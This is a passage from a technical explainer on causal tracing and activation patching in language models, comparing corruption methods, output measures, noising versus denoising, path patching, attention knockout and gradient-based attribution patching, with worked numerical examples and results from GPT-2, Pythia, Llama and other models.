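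In the sentence about John and Mary, the choice of which tokens to corrupt affected how many of the three name mover heads the trace found. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", changing which name appears twice, every combination of corruption method and output measure missed at least two of them. They then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, changing the names available for the name movers to copy. Five of the six combinations now found all three heads, but none found the heads that control where the name movers attend.

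For exploratory searches, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ only slightly, because a small difference narrows down what a component responds to. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

### Unnatural states from natural prompts

With subject replacement, the clean and corrupted prompts are both ordinary sentences, but the patched run still combines parts of two computations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem geometrically. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and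 therefore outside the disc.

This example applies to patches that replace part of a state, such as a single neuron. Restoring a whole hidden state inserts a vector that the model did produce, but later layers still combine it with corrupted states at other tokens. Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with all three intervention methods they tested. They call the divergence harmless if it makes no difference to later computation and pernicious if it activates pathways that the model does not otherwise use. A pernicious patch might restore the right answer through a pathway that the model does not use in ordinary recall.

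Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that checking how far a patched state lies from natural ones is an unreliable safeguard. They added extra pathways to four language models, designed so that none was active on any of the test prompts. They ran 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successes had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state did worse than chance at identifying those successes in all four models, because their patched states tended to lie closer to natural states than those of the other successes.

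Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models. They limited the neurons in later layers to the ranges seen in natural runs and measured how much of the patched answer disappeared. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside those ranges. This is reassuring for the kind of model in which researchers first traced facts. However, the check was unreliable for planted pathways that used an unusual combination of neurons while keeping each neuron within its usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes in one experiment on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. The experimenters had trained that intervention to change the answer while excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal, a much more aggressive search than an ordinary trace.

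These results qualify the recommendation to use replacement. A natural corrupted prompt removes one source of abnormal behaviour, but the patch itself can still make the model behave abnormally.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Here $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ is a chosen wrong one, and the subscripts cl, $*$ and pt mark the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The effect on probability is $P_{pt}(r) - P_*(r)$, the indirect effect from the original method.

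The logit difference, LD, is the model's raw score for $r$ minus its score for $r'$. Zhang and Nanda normalise the change so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{pt} - \text{LD}_*}{\text{LD}_{cl} - \text{LD}_*}$$

KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token $t$ with those in the clean run:

$$D(P_{cl}\,\|\,P) = \sum_t P_{cl}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{cl}(t)}{P(t)}$$

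The effect of a patch is the reduction in this divergence, $D(P_{cl}\,\|\,P_*) - D(P_{cl}\,\|\,P_{pt})$.

Measuring the probability of the right answer can hide a component that makes that answer less likely. Suppose a model considers only "Paris", the right answer, and "Rome". The probability of "Paris" is then $1/(1+e^{-\text{LD}})$, where LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Restoring one attention head raises this logit difference by 1, and restoring another lowers it by 1.

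| Run | Logit difference | Normalised effect | Probability of "Paris" | Effect on probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +4 | – | 98.2% | – |
| Corrupted | −4 | – | 1.8% | – |
| Patched, helpful head | −3 | +0.125 | 4.7% | +2.9 points |
| Patched, harmful head | −5 | −0.125 | 0.7% | −1.1 points |

The two heads are equally strong, and the normalised logit difference reflects this. On the probability scale, the harmful head appears less than half as strong as the helpful one. Even a head that reduced the probability of "Paris" to zero could not score below −1.8 points, because "Paris" has only that much probability to lose in the corrupted run.

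Zhang and Nanda encountered this problem with a head that works against the right name in the John and Mary task. Replacement had reduced the average probability of the right name to 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or lower. This head's effect on probability was −0.022, so they missed it with that measure, but they found it with both logit difference and KL divergence. Noise left the average probability at 0.13, so it had more room to fall, and they found the head with probability too.

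The logit difference also suits transformers because the vector a component adds to the hidden state changes it by an amount roughly independent of what other components add. The corresponding change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point in one context and by 40 in another. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise every candidate's logit equally, such as a head that favours names in general in the John and Mary task.

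However, a patch can also improve the logit difference by damaging the model. In the example above, suppose a patch disrupts the corrupted run so badly that the model scores "Paris" and "Rome" equally. The logit difference rises from −4 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.5, although the patch carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend examining the scores for the right and wrong answers separately to detect such cases.

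KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and it registers harmful components as well as helpful ones. It also registers changes unrelated to the fact, such as a shift in probability between two irrelevant words. Measures based on rank or accuracy change only when the answer crosses a threshold, so they can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to push it across.

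The choice of measure can change where an effect appears to be, as well as its size. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP windows over all layers and compared the totals for the last and middle tokens of the subject. With replacement, the last token's total was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the original corruption method, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total when measured by logit difference. The prominence of the last subject token when tracing facts therefore depends partly on measuring probability.

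Unstable normalised scores have affected published results. An earlier arithmetic study divided changes in probability by the corrupted or patched probability and found a very sharp peak. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the peak under replacement and attributed its sharpness largely to tiny denominators. *Trust, but Don't Verify* limited the influence of such cases by clipping values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its scores could exceed 1 when a patch moved the prediction further than the clean run had. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* expressed effects as percentages to compare models that differ in confidence. It also compared the models at matched confidence to test whether differences in confidence explained the gap between them.

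More recent guidance still supports using the logit difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that it is often more informative than the raw probability of one token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures conflict. None of these measures is designed for a backdoor whose behaviour is a whole response, a problem discussed in a later section.

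### One layer at a time or several together

Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs in windows of layers because restoring single modules had little effect. Zhang and Nanda tested how much of the peak comes from restoring the layers together. They restored each MLP module alone, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers jointly. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the summed peak for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Other combinations of corruption and measure typically gave a joint peak at least 20% higher than the summed peak. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak at layer 15.

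The nonlinear relation between logit difference and probability can account for some of this excess. Suppose the logit difference in the corrupted run is −6 and restoring each of three layers adds 2. In the two-answer model above, restoring one layer raises the probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, a gain of about 1.6 points, so the three separate gains sum to about 4.7 points. Restoring all three brings the logit difference to 0 and the probability to 50%, a gain of nearly 50 points. This joint gain is more than ten times the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers' effects on the logit difference only add.

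Zhang and Nanda also found an excess with the logit difference, so this cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that a restored window may also stop corrupted information from passing through the layers it covers, or that those layers may jointly perform a computation that none can perform alone. They recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

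In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that single effects can also overstate a joint one. In GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by more, so also replacing the other 118 reversed some of the damage. They prove that the effect of patching a set equals the sum of the single effects plus a term for every pair and every larger group within it, so single effects alone are not enough to predict the effect of a joint patch.

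*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for a set of components, of a fixed size, that best achieves the chosen effect when intervened on together. Ordinary tracing is the special case where the set has one component. This method doesn't assume that the important layers are adjacent, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly with their size.

### Restoring clean states or inserting corrupted ones

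Instead of restoring clean states, an experimenter can copy corrupted states into a clean run and measure whether the answer disappears. Researchers call restoring "denoising" and inserting damage "noising", even when neither involves Gaussian noise. Denoising tests whether restoring a part is sufficient to bring the answer back while the input remains damaged, and noising tests whether the answer depends on that part when everything else is intact.

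Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two small circuits in which parts A and B feed a third part that produces the answer. In an AND circuit, the answer requires both A and B, just as the cure in Pearl's example required both the drug and the aspirin. Restoring A alone therefore doesn't bring the answer back, but inserting a corrupted A destroys it. In an OR circuit, either part is enough, so restoring A brings the answer back, and inserting a corrupted A does no harm because B still works.

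Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the gap between the two directions as an interaction. Write $Y$ for the output measure in each of the four runs:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restore}} - Y_{\text{insert}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This equals the effect of inserting damage, $Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{insert}}$, minus the effect of restoring, $Y_{\text{restore}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$. The values below are for part A, with an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The last row describes a circuit in which A and B each contribute half of the output.

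| Circuit | Output after restoring A | Output after corrupting A | Effect of restoring | Effect of inserting damage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Half from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both kinds of interaction occur in GPT-2 small. Some heads take over copying the name when an experimenter disables the name movers. These backup heads score low when damaged, because the name movers still copy the name. Heads that detect a repeated name score almost zero when restored, because their output is useful only if other heads are working too.

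Restoring can also hide the early steps of a process. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects what the head copied. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Inserting damage reveals the head, the neuron and both words. Similarly, in the Space Needle trace, restoring the state at the end of "Needle" shows that this state can bring back "Seattle", but not that the model would fail without it.

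Running both the damage and restoration experiments helps show how connections between components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assigns a connection to an AND relation if it matters only in the damage experiment, to an OR relation if it matters only in the restoration experiment, and treats its contribution as additive if it matters in both. The two searches must be equally strict. Otherwise, an additive connection can pass one threshold, miss the other and look like an AND or an OR.

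To measure how often the choice of direction matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each kind of effect and correlated the rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. In the John and Mary task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15. They also proved that the interaction has an upper bound, which shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations become more alike. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, since replacing "she" with "he" is a small change.

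This result is another reason to prefer closely matched prompts, and an experimenter who has to use very different prompts should therefore test both directions. Noise that obscures a whole name is a large change, so the direction may also matter in fact traces made with noise.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, inserts damage by default and offers restoration for finding components that can reverse a preference on their own. It reserves setting activations to zero for experiments with no natural second prompt to contrast with the first, and warns that zeros are outside the model's normal range. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches from unrelated states. If an unrelated state restores the answer as well as the intended one does, the effect does not depend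 on the information the experimenter meant to restore.

### The choices side by side

| Choice | Option | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Gaussian noise | No similar subject has the same number of tokens | Abnormal behaviour; results depend on the noise level |
| Corruption | Replacement subject | A matched prompt with a different answer exists | The trace misses whatever the two subjects share |
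| Difference between prompts | Small | Finding out what a component responds to | Important parts may behave identically in both runs |
| Difference between prompts | Large | Confirming a hypothesis about a whole mechanism | The two patching directions may disagree |
| Measure | Probability | Comparing results with the original traces | It can hide harmful components and exaggerate changes near a threshold |
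| Measure | Logit difference | Most searches with a clear right and wrong answer | It can rise because the patch damages the wrong answer |
| Measure | KL divergence | The whole next-token distribution matters | It also registers irrelevant changes |
| Layers | One at a time | The first pass | Individual effects may be too small to detect |
| Layers | A window | Single layers have little effect | The effect cannot be assigned to one layer |
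| Direction | Restore clean states | Finding parts that can bring the answer back | It misses parts that work only in combination |
| Direction | Insert corrupted states | Finding parts that the answer depends on | It misses parts that have a backup |

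## Narrowing the search to heads and paths at a bearable cost

Tracing a single fact can take thousands of runs. In GPT-2 XL, a ten-token prompt has 480 hidden states (48 layers × 10 tokens), and ten noise samples bring the total to 4,800 patched runs. For 1,000 facts, the total is 4.8 million. It grows much faster if the experimenter wants to know which attention head or MLP neuron matters, because each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 heads and 6,400 neurons. For one ten-token prompt, the totals are:

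| Part patched | Number of parts | Patched runs with ten noise samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of one token after one layer | 480 | 4,800 |
| One attention head at one token | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| One MLP neuron at one token | 3,072,000 | about 31 million |

Larger models and longer prompts make an exhaustive search impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Replacing the subject instead of adding noise removes the need for ten samples, but this reduces the computation only tenfold. To reduce it further, experimenters search in stages or estimate the effects from gradients.

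### From layers to heads

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching large parts first, then smaller ones, and finally testing which of them interact. In GPT-2 XL, the first stage would be the usual grid of 480 hidden states. If the effects are concentrated at the last subject token and the final token, the second stage patches each MLP and attention module at those two tokens in all 48 layers, which takes 192 runs. If single modules have too little effect, this stage can patch windows of layers instead. If attention at the final token stands out in ten layers, the third stage patches the 250 heads in those layers. The three stages take 922 runs per noise sample, or 9,220 with ten noise samples, which is about a thirteenth of the runs needed to test every head at every token.

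Patching a large part of the network at once saves computation, but it can show little effect even when smaller parts inside it matter. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that when GPT-2 small does the John and Mary task, head 0 of layer 10 is a name mover, while head 7 of the same layer pushes the output away from the right name. Patching the whole layer's attention output would combine these effects, which would partly cancel.

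Kramár and colleagues tested a search that patches fixed blocks of components, then checks the components inside the blocks with the largest effects. Larger blocks mean fewer blocks to test but more components to check inside each promising one.

### Path patching

Patching a head shows how much it matters but not which later components use its output, because the patch affects everything that follows. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's output and amplifies the signal.

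Suppose that in the first arrangement, B doubles A's value and passes the result to the output. In the second, A adds its value directly to the output, and B adds a copy of that value. Raising A by 1 raises the output by 2 in both cases. If we hold B fixed while raising A by 1, the output doesn't change in the first arrangement and rises by 1 in the second.

Path patching does this in a real model. It changes what one component passes to another while holding the other routes fixed. Wang and colleagues introduced it under this name, inserting altered activations into an intact run. To test the connection from head A to a later head B:

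1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and store the output of every attention head.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the altered run, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the input that B receives.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give B the recorded input, and let everything after B respond as usual. Measure the change in the output.

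If the receiver is the model's output instead of another head, step 2 already gives the result. Step 2 recomputes the MLP modules, so a "direct" path in this experiment bypasses other attention heads but may still pass through MLP modules.

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in different layers. Wang and colleagues avoided testing every pair by working backwards from the output. For the altered prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was the obvious answer. They first patched each head's direct path to the output. Patching this path greatly reduced the logit difference between the two names for three heads, the name movers, and greatly increased it for two others.

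The researchers then made the name movers the receivers. An attention head compares a query, computed at the token gathering information, with a key at each token it can attend to, and these comparisons determine where it attends. Four earlier heads strongly affected the name movers' queries, steering their attention away from the repeated name. Repeating this process, together with other experiments, produced an account involving 26 heads, or 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position.

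According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the method to any number of paths, treating the network as a general graph of computations. The number of paths that matter depends on whether the experimenter restores activations or damages them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the attention head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". If the experimenter inserts damage instead, those two paths must stay intact, and so must the path from the head to the neuron.

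### Attention knockout

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to find out when information about a fact reaches the final token. This method prevents one token from attending to another in chosen layers.

The weight that token $r$ gives to token $c$ depends on the match between $r$'s query $q_r$ and $c$'s key $k_c$, plus a mask term $M_{rc}$:

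$$A_{rc} = \frac{\exp(q_r \cdot k_c/\sqrt{d} + M_{rc})}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_r \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{rj})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The mask is normally zero for tokens that $r$ may attend to. Setting $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. If a head's weights are 0.6 on "Needle", 0.3 on "is" and 0.1 on "in", blocking "Needle" raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Some of the damage from a knockout could therefore come from this extra weight instead of the missing information.

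Geva and colleagues used CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. In separate runs, they blocked the final token from attending to the subject tokens, to the other earlier tokens, or to itself, and measured the relative change in the probability of the predicted answer. The method needs no noise and takes three runs per layer, or 144 per prompt in GPT-2 XL.

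One set of knockout experiments blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer may already have moved in an earlier one. Blocking several layers together reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it. Information can also travel from the subject to the final token through another token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) blocked most of the relation tokens from attending to the subject, and concluded from the resulting change that the right answer can already have moved into those tokens. A knockout that blocks only the final token's attention to the subject leaves this route open.

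### Three steps of recall

The knockouts and further experiments led Geva and colleagues to a three-step account of how a model recalls a fact.

The first step is subject enrichment, in which early MLP modules add information associated with the subject to the state at the last subject token. To measure this, the experimenters converted that hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, using the operation the model applies to its final state. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

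The share of related tokens rose through the layers to almost 50%. In GPT-2 XL, the average of the subject's initial token vectors gave a share of only 4.1%, so the model must have added most of the information later. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP modules reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention modules reduced it by less than 30%.

This measure counts related words rather than facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". Geva and colleagues acknowledge that converting a state into tokens is only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers.

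The second step is relation propagation, in which the final token collects information about what the prompt asks for. Blocking the final token's attention to the non-subject tokens reduced the answer's probability by 35–45%, while blocking its attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%, but in later layers. The order was the same when the prompt put the relation before the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockouts on English and non-English prompts, marking the relation tokens by hand and blocking six layers at a time. Both kinds of information moved in layers 10–20, so the two stages may not be as distinct in every model.

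The third step is attribute extraction, in which attention in the upper layers takes the requested fact from the enriched subject state. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues converted each attention output at the final token into a ranking of tokens. The predicted answer ranked first in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they blocked attention to the subject, the 68.2% fell to 30.2%. When later attention layers received the subject's states from early layers instead of enriched ones, extraction fell by up to 50%, which connects the third step to the first.

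This account differs from Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, in which MLP modules supply the fact and attention copies it to the end. The answer's average rank was about 1,000 out of roughly 50,000 tokens in the subject state from which attention extracted it. If attention only copied that state, we would expect the answer to rank much higher there. The state might instead represent the answer in a form the token ranking can't show, but attention would then at least have to translate it.

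Geva and colleagues also found heads whose weights linked a subject token directly to the answer in 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, so attention weights may store some facts. The balance between module types also varies by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLP modules at the last subject token.

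### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Staged searches reduce the number of patches to run, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all patches at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda treats each patch as a small change to the corrupted run and uses gradients to predict its effect.

Let $f(a)$ be the output measure when a chosen activation has the value $a$ and the rest of the corrupted run proceeds as usual. The activation is $a_*$ in the corrupted run and $a_{cl}$ in the clean run. Exact patching measures $f(a_{cl}) - f(a_*)$. For a small change, the gradient $\nabla f(a_*)$, which contains the rate of change of $f$ in each coordinate, gives:

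$$f(a_{cl}) - f(a_*) \approx (a_{cl} - a_*) \cdot \nabla f(a_*)$$

The estimated effect is the difference between the clean and corrupted activations, multiplied by the gradient of the output measure. Two forward passes, one clean and one corrupted, provide the activations. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, calculates the gradients for every activation in a single backward pass. To estimate the effect of inserting corrupted activations into a clean run, the experimenter takes the gradient in the clean run instead.

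Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda calculates that this reduces the compute needed to search every head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL by a factor of about 30,000. With ten noise samples, each sample needs its own forward and backward pass, but the clean pass runs only once. The total is then equivalent to 31 forward passes, whether the experimenter wants the effects of heads, neurons or both.

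Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the output measure is their product. The corrupted value is (1, 2) and the clean value is (1.5, 3). The gradient of $xy$ is $(y, x)$, which is (2, 1) at the corrupted value. Multiplying each coordinate's change by its gradient and adding the results gives an estimated effect of 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The exact effect is 1.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 2.5, so the estimate is 20% too low.

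If the clean value is instead (3, 6), the difference between the runs is four times as large. The estimate rises to 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8, but the exact effect is 3 × 6 − 1 × 2 = 16. The error has grown sixteenfold, from 0.5 to 8. This is why Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for whole hidden states. Kramár and colleagues likewise suggest exact patching for layers and windows. There are relatively few of these, so it makes sense to use exact patching early in a search and gradients later.

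The same method can score connections between components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy scored each connection by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of the next, then kept the connections with the highest scores. This method, which they call edge attribution patching, needs a small, fixed number of passes instead of one forward pass per connection (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

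### Where the gradient misleads

Attribution patching can miss a component if the gradient is close to zero. Attention weights often cause this problem. When a head splits its attention between two tokens, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. Suppose $s$ is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the curve is almost flat at both ends. Its slope there is about 0.0025, so the gradient-based estimate of the fall is only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

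Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys. They correct these errors by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this recovers the full change in the weight. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A component can also have direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The cancellation matters less when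 averaging over many prompts, because it tends to be specific to one prompt.

Using KL divergence from the clean run as the output measure can also cause trouble. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the clean run itself, so its gradient there is zero and every component would score zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using other measures.

Another remedy is to average gradients from several points between the two runs. In the product example, the gradient at the halfway point is (2.5, 1.25), which gives 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 × 1.25 = 2.5, the exact effect. EAP-IG, the version for connections, takes gradients at points between the two inputs instead of patching each component separately, so it still scores all connections together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a remedy for scores that are small only because the gradient is close to zero.

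Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to shortlist components and then check the top ones with exact patching. The check removes false alarms but can't recover components that attribution patching missed. To estimate what they might have missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. They tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using prompts that included one asking for Barcelona's country, with Barcelona replaced by Beijing. Attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, and the corrections improved it further. They assessed only whether it ranked the right components highly, not whether it estimated the size of their effects accurately.

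### How close the estimates come to exact patching

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes directly, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a correction that takes into account how the gradient changes along the patch. If $\delta$ is the difference between the activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the corrected estimate is:

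$$\nabla f(a_*) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

In the product example, the second term is 0.5 for the small change and 8 for the large one, exactly the missing amounts. Real networks are more complicated, so Zhang and Wang also divided the patch into five steps and corrected each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

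| Task and model | No correction | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The estimates were much worse for facts than for names, and the correction helped much less. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since the experimenters swapped names in one task and inserted a random token in the other. Averaging gradients over ten points also left an error of about 41% for facts in Gemma-2-2B. An error this large is surprising because both methods should approach exact patching as the number of steps increases. The output might change abruptly along the path, or the exact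 and approximate measurements might not have matched in some other way. Either way, attribution scores for facts are best used to make a shortlist, with the final effects measured exactly.

Zhang and Wang also provide a warning score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the original estimate. In the product example, the score is 0.25 for the small change and 1 for the large one. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. In GPT-2, the score flagged a head that detects repeated names. Exact patching ranked this head 7th, attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

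In other architectures, estimated and exact effects can be nearly uncorrelated. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that convert images and instructions into robot actions. In one model, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089 and not statistically significant. When the experimenters changed a direction in the instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of any change, but the effect measured by exact patching was negative.

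A few exact measurements can also correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They patched a small sample of components exactly, added the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates, and used the remaining time to check the largest ones. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, since using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

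Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from one set of factual prompts and used it to correct average effects on new prompts. This reduced the error in those averages by 75–79% without any exact patching on the new prompts. Learning the typical errors does require exact measurements, so the method saves computation overall only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts. It increased the error by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the heads they measured were unrepresentative.

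## Checking that the trace shows recall and holds in other models

Even an exactly measured effect does not show how the model reached its answer. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born or because her name looks Swedish. A filter for correct answers keeps both kinds of completion, and averaging their traces can produce one clear peak.

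### Separating recall from guesswork

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, traced different kinds of prediction separately. They used seven relations, such as place of birth and country of citizenship, with at least five wordings of each, and considered the model's three most probable next tokens. They collected examples in four categories:

- Exact recall: the prediction is correct and appears for at least five wordings. The subject is popular enough on Wikipedia that the model has probably memorised the fact, and no filter detects a shortcut.
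- Heuristics: the subject is invented, so there is no fact to memorise, but the same prediction appears for at least five wordings. GPT-2 XL made the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan.
- Guesswork: the subject is real but obscure, and the prediction appears for only one wording. GPT-2 XL completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", although the right answer is Berlin.
- Generic language modelling: the prompt is the start of a Wikipedia sentence that doesn't continue with a name or number.

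The filters look for three shortcuts. The prediction may repeat part of the subject's name. The model may give the predicted place when asked where a person's name is common. It may also give the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject, which means the rest of the prompt is enough to suggest that answer.

The table gives the number of examples, with the number of distinct facts in brackets.

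| Category | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |
| Heuristics | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
| Guesswork | 3,282 (3,181) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
| Generic language modelling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

They traced 1,000 examples from each category. Only exact recall produced the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the final token mattered most. For heuristics, no position was decisive, although the last subject token mattered more than it did for generic text. The two Llama models led to the same conclusions as GPT-2 XL.

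These results support Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, because the peak appears where recall is most likely and is absent where the model has no fact to recall. But when Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristic predictions and 330 guesses, the peak returned, although 67% of the examples came from categories that don't have it. If restoring the MLP outputs recovered 30% of the lost probability for exact recall and 3% for everything else, the average for this mixture would be about 12%, four times the effect for the prompts that aren't exact recall.

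The effect of attention knockout also differed between the categories. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject reduced the prediction's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. When a prompt's wording alone suggested the answer, the same knockout made the prediction more likely.

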